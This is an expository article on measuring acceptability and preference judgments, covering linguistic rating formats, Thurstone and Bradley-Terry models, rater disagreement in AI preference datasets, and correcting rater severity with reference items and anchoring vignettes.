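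Jon Sprouse and colleagues objected in 2018 that linguists' yes-or-no judgments predict the ratings better than the language model does. For sentences from journals, the judgments had a correlation of 0.71 with average ratings, compared with 0.40 for the model. For textbook sentences, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51. Lappin and Lau replied that a list of linguists' judgments is not a grammar, and that treating it as a grammar's output assumes what is in dispute.

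Squaring the correlations between pass-or-fail judgments and average ratings shows that pass or fail accounts for about half of the variation in ratings of the journal sentences, and three quarters for the textbook sentences. These samples favor a two-way division because linguists chose many of the examples to illustrate contrasts. Lau and colleagues make a similar point about height, which looks like a yes-or-no property if you compare only very tall people with very short ones.

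More recent work weakens the argument from prediction. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether they express it grammatically. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge" because people seldom write about several moons.

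If this is right, probabilities should be most informative when two sentences share a message. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. For the pairs with human ratings, a larger difference in probability tended to go with a larger difference in acceptability. When they pooled sentences without regard to message, the probabilities were poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even after corrections such as SLOR. A random grammatical sentence would score higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

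In their account, each sentence either follows the grammar or doesn't, and the degrees of acceptability come from how likely the message and the errors are. So a model's probabilities can track graded ratings even if the grammar behind them is categorical. Lappin also leaves the question open in 2026.

An output can get a middling rating for reasons other than middling quality, and researchers need more than average ratings to find out why.

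### Four kinds of "slightly better"

Now suppose that raters compare two explanations of a tax rule, and the dataset ends up with the label "slightly better". At least four situations could have produced it:

- **A small difference.** The explanations have the same content and one is a little clearer. Everyone who reads them agrees.
- **A divided population.** One explanation is 50 words long and the other 350. Some raters strongly prefer the short one and almost as many strongly prefer the long one, so a strong disagreement averages out to a weak preference.
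- **Conflicting criteria.** One explanation is much easier to follow but gets a filing deadline wrong. A rater sees two large differences, which nearly cancel.
- **An unsure rater.** The explanations reach different totals and the rater can't check the sums. The rater picks one and marks the preference as slight.

A developer can see that the population is divided by looking at the individual labels, if it stores more than the average. Asking about accuracy and clarity separately shows when those criteria conflict. Repeating the same question may identify unsure raters, since people asked for an opinion they don't have (which survey researchers call a non-attitude) may answer differently the next time. But repetition won't identify an unsure rater who always falls back on the longer answer, because their ratings will be consistent.

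### Why raters disagree about AI answers

The best evidence on how common each situation is concerns divided raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with every rater's judgment. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked their preferences as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper counted a one-point gap between two answers as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

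Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

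| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
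| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from mistakes by raters. The table makes that plausible, as length is the most common cause in both datasets and errors account for a much smaller share. But they inferred the causes from the answers. If two answers differ mainly in length, some raters may always prefer short answers, or each rater may be torn and choose differently on different days. Nobody rated the same pair twice, so the study shows that raters often disagree but can't distinguish these two cases or show how stable the disagreement is.

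Reward models don't handle these pairs well. Zhang and colleagues trained several on the two datasets and found that the models scored the two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. They also tested whether a small gap between the scores predicted disagreement. The Bradley-Terry models achieved between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

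The problem is partly that a single score can't show how much raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts both an average score for each answer and how much people's scores vary around it. In their scheme, a rater calls two answers tied if the scores differ by less than 0.5, and calls one significantly better if they differ by at least 1.5. If the average difference between two answers is zero, a model with one score per answer treats them as tied, however much raters disagree. But the share of raters who call them tied depends on how much the differences they perceive vary. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of raters will call the answers tied. With a standard deviation of 2, only about 20% will, and about 45% will call one answer or the other significantly better.

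The new models predicted which answer raters preferred about as well as the old ones did, and were better at detecting disagreement between raters, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the whole spread of ratings from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are improvements, but they are still far from reliable detection.

Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref, and it declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on.

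### When a weaker training signal is justified

A developer can weaken the signal from a label by aiming for a smaller gap between the two scores, or by giving the label less weight so that other evidence can more easily outweigh it. Either method could suit a rating of "slightly better", depending on what produced the rating.

When raters all notice that one explanation is a little clearer than another, they have given good evidence of a small improvement. A small difference like this justifies a smaller gap between the two scores, at least when the developer wants scores to reflect how much an improvement is worth. It doesn't justify giving the label less weight, because the label is reliable.

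When a rater is unsure which answer is better, the developer has reason to give the rating less weight, and might also record the doubt with a soft label, such as a 60% chance that the first answer is better. But if the rater was unsure because they couldn't check the sums, one of the totals may be badly wrong, and an accountant might call the other answer significantly better. It would make more sense to send the pair to an accountant than to train the model to treat the two answers as almost equal.

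When criteria conflict, a smaller gap is right only if the developer accepts how the rater weighed them. The developer may care far more about the wrong deadline than the rater did. Separate labels for accuracy and clarity would let the developer train strongly for both and decide how to balance them. The developer can't recover the separate differences in accuracy and clarity from a single "slightly better".

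A divided population is the hardest case. If half of the raters prefer a short explanation and half prefer a long one, equal scores predict the split correctly, but training toward equal scores doesn't teach a model to give each person the length they want. Zhang and colleagues suggest detecting such pairs and removing them or treating them separately. What to do depends on the cause of the disagreement. If the prompt has several readings, the model can ask which one the user meant, and if people disagree about length, it can let them choose. A close vote on whether to refuse a dangerous request doesn't make either answer safe, so the developer needs a policy for those cases.

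## Choosing a response format

Before correcting how raters use a scale, a researcher has to decide what to ask them. According to the practical guide *Acceptability Ratings in Linguistics*, linguists mostly use four formats: yes-or-no questions, choices between two sentences, rating scales, and magnitude estimation, in which people make up their own numbers relative to a reference sentence. All four also work as questions about AI output:

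| Format | Question about a sentence | Question about an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is "The striker must have fouled deliberately the goalkeeper" acceptable? | Is this explanation of the tax rule good enough to use? |
| Choice between two | Which is more acceptable, "fouled deliberately the goalkeeper" or "deliberately fouled the goalkeeper"? | Which of these two explanations is better? |
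| Labeled rating scale | How acceptable is this sentence, from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable)? | How good is this explanation, from 1 (useless) to 7 (perfect)? |
| Magnitude estimation | If the reference sentence scores 100, what does this sentence score? | If the reference explanation scores 100, what does this one score? |

A yes-or-no question gets the least information from each person, but averaging the answers of several people can still give a graded score. With four judges, the share who accept a sentence can be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and with 100 judges it can take 101 values.

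A rating scale collects more information from each person but leaves more room for response habits. In *Rating or comparing?*, Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu (2026) list some from research on perception. Over many trials, people may shift their standard to suit the items they see, try to stay consistent with answers they remember giving, or use only a few of the numbers. Choices between two items avoid these habits but don't show how large a difference is. Magnitude estimation seemed to offer a way to measure that size without the limits of a fixed scale.

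### What free numbers promised

Psychologists developed magnitude estimation to study sensations such as loudness. A person hears a tone and gives it a number, say 10. If the next tone sounds twice as loud, the person calls it 20, and if it sounds half as loud, 5. These numbers closely track the physical intensity of the tones.

In 1996, Ellen Gurman Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace argued that linguists should use magnitude estimation too. *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (Keller, 2003) describes the idea that linguists can estimate acceptability in the same way as brightness or loudness. If an informant gives the reference sentence 25 and finds the next sentence twice as acceptable, they give it 50.

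Bard and her colleagues thought ordinary rating scales were too crude for the information informants could give and for the theories linguists wanted to test. They expected two benefits from letting informants choose any number. First, informants could make finer distinctions. Someone who has given a sentence 7 out of 7 can't rate a better one any higher, but with free numbers they can always go higher or choose a number between two they have already used. Second, the numbers would measure distances between sentences, which linguists need if they want to add up the penalties for separate faults.

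Free numbers would also remove the ceiling on grades of preference strength, as prices do.

### Why the numbers are not true ratios

"Twice as acceptable" makes sense only if the scale has a true zero. Loudness has one in silence, but no sentence has exactly zero acceptability. Similarly, 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, because Celsius has an arbitrary zero; in Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Jon Sprouse argues in *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments* that informants have to invent their own zero, so each informant's numbers hold at most for that person and that reference sentence.

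Sprouse used data from roughly 20 experiments to test whether people treat the reference sentence as a unit of measurement. If they did, a linguist could use the results from one reference sentence to predict the results from another, but these predictions failed. Weskott and Fanselow (2008), in *Variance and Informativity in Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, add that in Sprouse's experiments, changing the reference sentence could even change how types of sentence ranked against each other.

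People also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable. Perhaps they treated the reference as a border between good and bad sentences instead of a unit of measurement.

If people's ratios are real, they must also follow the rules of arithmetic. Doubling something and then tripling it must give the same result as tripling it and then doubling it, and both must equal multiplying it by six. *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (Weskott and Fanselow, 2011) describes an experiment in which people adjusted the loudness of a tone by such steps. The order of the steps made no difference, but when people made a tone twice as loud and then three times as loud again, it ended up quieter than when they made it five times as loud in one step. For the acceptability of sentences, Sprouse reported in 2011 that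 even the order of the steps matters.

### Three experiments on German word order

Letting raters choose their own numbers could still be useful if it showed finer differences than other formats do, whether or not the numbers can be treated as ratios. Weskott and Fanselow tested this by having the same people judge the same German sentences in two formats, two weeks apart.

German articles show who does what to whom, so "that the president has received the sheik" can be *dass der Präsident den Scheich empfangen hat* or, with the object first, *dass den Scheich der Präsident empfangen hat*. Both are grammatical, but the object-first version sounds less natural out of context. The first experiment compared these two orders, and the second made the same comparison with indirect objects, as in "the monk has helped the hunter". The third compared three orders of a sentence with a subject and two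 objects, "Then the teacher explained the proof to the student."

The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the judgments came from word order. If free numbers carried more information about acceptability than the other formats, word order should have accounted for a larger share of the variation in the free-number judgments.

| Share of variation due to word order | Yes or no | 1 to 7 | Free numbers |
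|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 95% and 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Experiment 2 | 91% and 83% | 92% | 96% |
| Experiment 3, using averages for each sentence | not tested | 88% | 88% |
| Experiment 3, using averages for each person | not tested | 79% | 54% |

(The yes-or-no column has two figures because one group paired that format with the seven-point scale and another paired it with free numbers.)

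Free numbers did slightly better in the first two experiments, though Weskott and Fanselow consider the shares too similar to count as a real advantage. The shares were also calculated from averages for each sentence, and averaging over many people removes most of the differences in how individuals use numbers. The first two experiments could therefore hardly have detected a weakness caused by those differences.

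The third experiment could, because the researchers also worked with averages for each person, and there the share for free numbers fell to 54%. The likely reason, which Weskott and Fanselow offer as a conjecture, is that people used their freedom in different ways. One person may write 50 and 40 for two sentences where another writes 500 and 20, although they hear the same difference. The researchers had divided each number by the person's score for the reference sentence and taken logarithms, which reduces the influence of very large numbers, but they hadn't applied a z-score, which would also have corrected for how widely each person spreads the numbers.

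All three experiments concern German word order, so they don't rule out that freely chosen numbers work better elsewhere. But the advantage claimed for them was general, so it should have appeared in these experiments too.

### Asking the same people and new people

A format can also be judged by whether it gives the same result twice. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, ran the broadest test of this. They started from the 150 contrasts that Sprouse and colleagues had sampled from *Linguistic Inquiry* and took one matched pair from each, which gave them 300 sentences. They then used four tasks:

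- **Rating scale.** People rated one sentence at a time with five unmarked buttons between "Bad" and "Good".
- **Magnitude estimation.** People gave each sentence a number relative to "Who said that my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?", which counted as 100.
- **Matched pairs.** People chose the more acceptable sentence of a pair that linguists had contrasted, or called the two equally acceptable.
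- **Random pairs.** People did the same with two sentences that the computer had drawn at random from all 300.

Each participant did one rating task and one choice task, with 40 items in each. After exclusions, 135 people did the rating scale and random pairs, and another 135 did magnitude estimation and matched pairs. Everyone then spent a few minutes looking for differences between pictures and answered the same questions again in a new order. Both rounds took place in one session of a little over half an hour, so some people may have remembered their answers, and the retest can't show whether they would have answered the same way a week later. Another 264 people did the tasks once.

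Langsford and colleagues first compared the sentences' average scores between rounds. The correlations were high for every task, though somewhat lower with new people than with the same people. This drop was large for magnitude estimation, but using z-scores made it much smaller, which suggests that much of it came from differences in how individuals used the numbers. The rating scale showed no significant drop when z-scores were used.

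They also looked at the conclusions a linguist would draw. For each of the 150 matched pairs, they tested whether the answers differed significantly between the two sentences, and recorded a null decision if they didn't. A decision was inconsistent if it was significant in one round and null in the other.

| Measure | Inconsistent, same people | Inconsistent, new people | Null decisions in first round |
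|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Matched pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Random pairs, converted to a Thurstone scale | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms and z-scores | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms only | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| Random pairs, share of wins | 26 | 27 | 49 |

The last column is needed because a measure that never found a difference would be perfectly consistent but useless. The measures differed significantly in null decisions but not in inconsistent ones, so the table doesn't establish whether rating scales or matched pairs are more consistent. It does establish that matched pairs are the most sensitive format, since they left only 11 of the 150 contrasts undecided, a quarter as many as magnitude estimation with logarithms alone.

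With matched pairs, people significantly favored the sentence that linguists had called worse on 14 contrasts, while no other measure produced this result more than twice. When the researchers recalculated the results with fewer participants, only matched pairs sometimes produced a significant preference for one sentence in one round and the other in the next.

Langsford and colleagues think most of the 14 are real but tiny preferences that the other measures weren't sensitive enough to detect. In a few cases, the comparison may have created the preference. When people saw "There are leaves burnt" and "There are leaves green" together, they chose the second, contrary to the linguists' judgment. When they rated the sentences separately, they rated "burnt" higher. The sentences differ in only one word, and "green" goes so naturally with "leaves" that people comparing them side by side may have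 responded to that rather than to the grammar.

The scoring may also have contributed. The researchers counted "equally acceptable" responses together with votes for the sentence the linguists had not chosen. If most people saw no difference, the linguists' choice could get well under half the responses even though hardly anyone preferred the other sentence.

Magnitude estimation was also slow. For people who answered once, the session with magnitude estimation and matched pairs took 31 minutes on average, compared with 21 for the rating scale and random pairs. Part of the extra time probably went into training, since participants first practiced by estimating the lengths of lines.

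### Turning choices into distances

Two rows of the table use the same set of choices between randomly paired sentences. Scoring each sentence by how often it won gave the worst results of all, but fitting a statistical model to the choices did nearly as well as the rating scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the basic method for such models in 1927.

Thurstone assumed that an item doesn't make exactly the same impression every time. When people compare A and B, the difference they perceive varies around the true difference, and they pick whichever item seems better at that moment. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

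P(A preferred to B) = Φ((a − b)/σ)

Here a and b are the average impressions, σ is the standard deviation of the perceived difference, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve.

Suppose people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 84% of the time. By the formula, A is 0.5σ above B and B is 1σ above C, so A must be 1.5σ above C, and people should prefer A to C 93% of the time. Direct comparisons of A and C aren't needed to calculate this distance, but they can be used to check the model.

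This is why random pairs are enough. The 300 sentences can form 44,850 different pairs, and the 135 participants made 5,400 choices in the first round, which cover at most 12% of them. Each sentence was compared with several others, which were compared with others in turn, and these chains of comparisons place all the sentences on one scale. The model also adjusts for each sentence's opponents, since a mediocre sentence that happens to be paired with terrible ones will have a misleadingly high share of wins. Langsford and colleagues' version also estimates how variable each person's judgments are, and how large a difference that person must perceive before they stop answering "equally acceptable".

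The resulting scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with those from the rating scale, as high as when the researchers repeated one of these measures with new people. Schütze and Sprouse warned that the steps of a rating scale may be uneven, but choices involve no steps. If uneven steps had seriously distorted the ratings, the two sets of scores should have correlated less strongly. However, the scores are averages over many people, so the result doesn't show that any one person's steps were even.

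Choices between items don't always show how far apart the items are. Matched pairs can't show this, because nothing connects one pair to the next. The same problem arises across prompts when raters only compare answers to the same prompt. If everybody prefers A to B, the gap must be large, but only comparisons with items in between can show how large.

The model also assumes that raters form one community with a single scale, so two groups with opposite tastes look like one group that finds the items equal. Because it measures distance in units of variation, it has the same trouble with obvious spelling mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model. And it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also tends to prefer A to C, but Langsford and colleagues cite older studies in which acceptability judgments broke this rule.

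AI answers could break it easily. Suppose a rater prefers whichever of two explanations is better on at least two of three criteria:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose response A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. No ratings of the three on a single scale can reproduce these preferences.

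### Ratings and choices for AI answers

For sentences, the rating scale and the choices gave nearly the same scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found much less agreement for AI answers. The researchers used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Four people judged every item, and the researchers pooled three of the four judgments. They then treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner and checked whether the two formats agreed. They did the same for 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as the judge.

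| Result for a pair of answers | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tied, but the choice had a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings had a winner, but the choice was a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The formats had opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and choices gave different results on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format, and ties don't mean the same thing in both. Two answers tie in the ratings if they get the same score, which happens often because around 80% of the ratings were above 4. A person who gives two answers a 6 may still see which is better. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever its preference changed with the order.

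Still, ties don't explain all of the disagreement between ratings and choices. If the two had been unrelated but had produced the same proportions of ties and wins, they would have agreed on 33% of the pairs by chance, not far below the actual 40.6%. In pairs where both formats had a winner, it was the same answer about two thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the format, because the ratings and the choices came from different people, and people disagree a lot about AI answers even within one format. In Bansal and colleagues' data, a fourth rater's choices matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. To separate the effect of the format from ordinary disagreement, they would have needed a second group of people to repeat the same task, as Langsford and colleagues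 had. Bansal and colleagues did pool different sets of three raters out of the four, and the result hardly changed, but any two such sets share at least two raters, so they are not independent groups.

When people saw both answers in a pair together and rated each from 1 to 7, the ratings disagreed on 58% of pairs with ratings of the answers shown separately, even though both used the same scale. So either people judge answers differently when they see them side by side, or the ratings are very noisy.

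Some raters' comments support the first explanation. In one pair, people who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions. Other evidence is consistent with noise. Pairs that got different results in the two formats tended to have smaller rating gaps, which are easier to reverse by chance.

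The contrast with the sentence experiments doesn't mean that AI answers can't be rated. Langsford and colleagues used sentences ranging from perfect to terrible and averaged nearly 20 ratings for each, while Bansal and colleagues pooled three judgments of answers that came from the same model and were mostly decent. Sentences that similar in quality, rated by so few judges, would probably have produced many disagreements too.

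The choice of format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and had each pick the best of 64 drafts for 553 new instructions. Human raters then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in both formats. When raters chose between the two answers, a randomly picked draft won 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for drafts picked by the model trained on ratings and 45.1% for those picked by the model trained on choices. When they rated the answers separately, the model trained on choices lost its clear lead. It improved on the random draft by 4.3 points and the model trained on ratings by 5.0, a difference too small to favor the latter.

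### Matching the format to the purpose

Asking raters to choose between two versions is the best way to detect whether one is better. The researcher should test several examples of each contrast, so that an incidental detail in one example can't decide the result.

A rating scale with z-scores is usually the practical way to place many items on one scale. A researcher can add a new item by collecting ratings for it alone, whereas adding one to a Thurstone scale requires comparing it with items already on the scale. In Langsford and colleagues' data, about 13 ratings per sentence brought reliability close to its maximum, though answers of similar quality may need more. If most ratings fall on two or three steps, comparing random pairs and fitting a Thurstone scale is worth the extra work, because people can often choose between two answers even when they would rate each a 6.

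Yes-or-no questions suit decisions with a real threshold, such as whether an answer breaks a safety rule. The share of people who say yes shows how clear the case is, but not how serious it is.

Letting raters choose any number is a poor way to measure acceptability, because it takes longer and adds variation without adding information. A developer who needs to know how much an improvement matters can instead ask raters to put a price on it or compare it with a reference improvement.

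How people will see the answers in practice also matters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule normally sees one explanation, and may never notice a flaw that would be obvious next to a better explanation. A developer who trains a model on choices between answers should therefore also have people rate its answers one at a time.

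## Putting raters on one scale with reference items

On any scale, one person's 5 may not mean the same as another's. Z-scores correct for this, but they can't show whether a sentence is good or just better than the others in the experiment.

Featherston faced this problem in a study of two German constructions that sound better with some verbs than with others. The ratings differed clearly between verbs, but they didn't show whether even the best combinations were fully acceptable. Featherston had therefore included five sentences of known acceptability in the experiment. Compared with these, the best combinations were marginal.

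### Building five levels

To find sentences of known level, Featherston tested 71 German and 60 English examples that ranged from perfect to very bad. He divided the range of judgments into five bands, A to E, and took sentences from the middle of each band that people had rated fairly consistently. These are some of his first English choices:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| A | The girls like to come to town with me on Saturday morning. |
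| B | Who do you doubt will finish the marathon inside four hours? |
| C | I offered Jack to come to my party, but he said he was busy. |
| D | The three friends like to meet and play in the evening poker. |
| E | The school children have finally finishing their drawings. |

Even the sentences at level E are understandable, because Featherston wanted to measure faults of structure and not degrees of gibberish.

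The poker sentence has much the same fault as the one about the striker who "fouled deliberately the goalkeeper", but it is at level D, while the striker sentence is at the middle level. So a researcher who wants a new reference item can't copy the fault of an old one and assume the level will be the same.

Featherston then explained the five levels to informants and asked them to sort sentences into them. They chose the right level or a neighboring one 91% of the time. Random sorting would do so 52% of the time if each level had the same number of sentences, so people could clearly use the scale. But the 91% includes answers that were off by one level, so one person's answer isn't enough to tell a B from a C.

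Gerbrich and colleagues published their English set in 2019. Schiele's *Standardized fillers for gradient benchmarking in acceptability judgment* (2026) presents a German one, which she tested in several experiments. Linguists can use such sets to compare results between experiments and between languages. Schiele also uses them to find raters with unusual answers, who may speak a different dialect or not know the language well.

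Researchers can show raters the reference items or hide them among the other sentences. In Featherston's "thermometer judgments", raters see a fairly unnatural sentence worth 20 and a fairly natural one worth 30, and place other sentences relative to these. The two sentences fix a position on the scale and the size of a unit, whereas magnitude estimation has only one reference sentence. When the reference items are hidden, raters score them in their usual way, so researchers can measure each person's rating habits. Hidden items suit a developer who wants to correct ratings afterwards, though ratings of the reference items may drift with repetition.

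### Reading two raters' scores

Suppose two people rate one sentence from each level on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Raters 1 and 2 agree on the order, but a rating of 5 means level C from rater 1 and level B from rater 2. If a rating drops from 5 to 3, the sentence is two levels worse on rater 1's scale but only one level worse on rater 2's.

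King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, describe a simple correction that works here, which is to replace each rating with its position relative to the same person's ratings of the reference items. With five items there are 11 possible positions, because a rating can be level with one of the items, in one of the four gaps between them, above A, or below E. A 4 from rater 2 falls between B and C, while a 4 from rater 1 is level with D. This correction doesn't assume that a rater's steps are even, but it gives only an order.

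For a cardinal scale, King and colleagues also give a formula that needs just two reference items. With level E as 0 and level A as 1, it is

level = (rating − rating of E) / (rating of A − rating of E)

A 5 from rater 1 becomes (5 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 0.5, and a 5 from rater 2 becomes (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. If the five levels are evenly spaced, C should be 0.5 and B should be 0.75, so the formula is right for rater 1 but slightly off for rater 2, who leaves two points between B and C but only one between other neighboring levels. A researcher who used only A and E as reference items would never notice the error.

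A real person's ratings also vary from one occasion to the next. If they vary by about one point, the average rating of four reference items at the same level still has a typical error of half a point. Rater 2's levels C, D and E are only one point apart, so measuring Rater 2's scale precisely would take many reference items.

Researchers can get more out of a limited number of ratings with a rater-severity model, which they fit to everyone's ratings at once. A simple version is

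rating = shift + stretch × level of the item + error

Each rater has a shift, which is low for severe raters, and a stretch, which is small for people who use little of the scale. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 3,358 people with questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. They found that a shift and a stretch described the differences between people well, apart from random error. But they warn that corrections for individuals are biased and noisy when each person answers only a few such questions, so they correct averages and other statistics for whole groups instead.

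King and colleagues' version allows for uneven steps by estimating the threshold at which each person moves from one answer to the next. A reward model can learn such thresholds too. Since the thresholds depend on known characteristics of each person, only some respondents have to rate the reference items. This saves money but works only if those characteristics predict how people use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues found that differences within demographic groups were large compared with differences between groups, so a developer would do better to give every rater the reference items.

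### When raters get different batches

Reference items also keep z-scores comparable when raters receive material of unequal quality. Suppose two raters use the scale exactly as rater 1 does, but one scores three translations from a strong system and the other scores three from a weak system. Both also score the same five reference translations, which they rate 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3.

| | Ratings | z-scores from own batch | z-scores from reference items |
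|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Weak system | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 | −1.26, −0.63, 0 |

The usual z-scores make the two systems look equal, although the strong system's translations are two points better on average. The z-scores in the last column, following a suggestion by Schiele, use each rater's mean and standard deviation for the reference items alone. Those are the same for both raters, so the difference between the systems remains. Pooling the reference items with the rest of the batch before calculating the mean would still hide part of the difference, because the weak translations would lower one rater's mean.

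WMT, a yearly conference that compares machine translation systems, has run into this problem. Its raters score translations from 0 to 100, and the organizers convert the scores to z-scores, sometimes for each rater and sometimes for each batch of 100 to 200 sentences (Knowles and Lo, 2024, *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*). In 2018, the standard batches contained equal shares of sentences from every system. From 2019, the organizers filled batches with randomly drawn documents so that raters would see whole documents, and a batch often couldn't cover all the systems. They kept using z-scores even though the batches were no longer comparable. Knowles argues in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (2021) that such changes call the validity of the published rankings into question.

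In 2022, WMT had several raters score the same set of translations. Knowles and Lo used this set to compare the raters and found that the raters used the scale very differently even when translation quality was the same. A shared set lets a researcher tell a severe rater from one who received bad translations.

### What reference items take for granted

King and colleagues developed their method for surveys. Their reference items are anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. In one survey, they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The respondents then answered the same question about five characters who lack clean drinking water. The characters range from Alison, whose neighbors are about to vote out their representative over the issue, to Moses, who can't vote and "suffers in silence".

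The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. After King and colleagues recoded the answers relative to the vignettes, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

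Another of their surveys allows a check against physical measurements. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, reports that Slovak respondents did much better than Chinese ones on an eye chart, but rated their own eyesight lower. Correcting the self-ratings with the vignettes reversed their order, so they agreed with the eye chart.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people use the answer categories in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees a vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error. The linguistic counterpart of the second assumption would fail for a sentence such as "The car needs washed", and a correction based on that sentence would treat differences in dialect as differences in raters' severity. Featherston's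 choice of consistently rated sentences reduces this risk.

Both assumptions can fail in practice. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues devised a test of the first in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. They asked people to describe and rate their own health, and in a later interview asked them to rate vignettes that were really descriptions of their own health. Someone who uses the scale consistently should give the same rating both times, unless the description left something out.

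*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* compares ratings of mobility and cognition with objective measurements in eight countries in Africa and Asia. Neither of the vignette method's two assumptions held between countries. Within countries, people in the African samples mostly understood the vignettes the same way, except in Tanzania. People in the Asian samples mostly did not, except in India. A developer who hires raters in several countries should therefore check the reference items separately in each one.

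### Sentences on the same scale as AI answers

The most ambitious use of the linguists' sentences would be to place them on the same scale as AI answers, so that a developer could report, for example, that an explanation of a tax rule is at level B. This would only work if the answers differed in well-formedness, and most of them probably don't.

*Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (Cao, Holt and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences from experts, a collection of texts and a language model. The sentences had to use particular verbs in particular structures, which is harder than writing freely. All three sources reliably produced natural sentences, though the experts' were the most natural. Cao and colleagues didn't measure how often chatbots write ill-formed sentences in ordinary answers. But 2026 models are much stronger, so in widely used languages such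 as English, nearly all of their sentences would probably be at level A.

If so, levels B to E are useless for comparing the answers. Similarly, *Anchoring Vignettes* points out that asking how mobile a person who can run 500 miles in a day is doesn't help to measure anybody else's mobility. Reference items are most informative when they are close to what people are rating, preferably with one on each side.

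The sentences would be more useful for a small model, or for translation into a language with little training text, where grammatical errors may still be common. Even then, the developer should ask raters separately how natural the language is. If raters give one overall score, a level C sentence has no clear place among explanations that are grammatical but get a filing deadline wrong. King and colleagues' assumption of vignette equivalence also requires all raters to place the items on a single dimension. Two raters might disagree about whether a grammatical error is worse than a wrong deadline without either of them being severe.

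### Scale use learned from sentences

A developer could still use the sentences to measure each rater's severity and then correct that person's ratings of AI answers. This works only if the rater has the same habits in both tasks.

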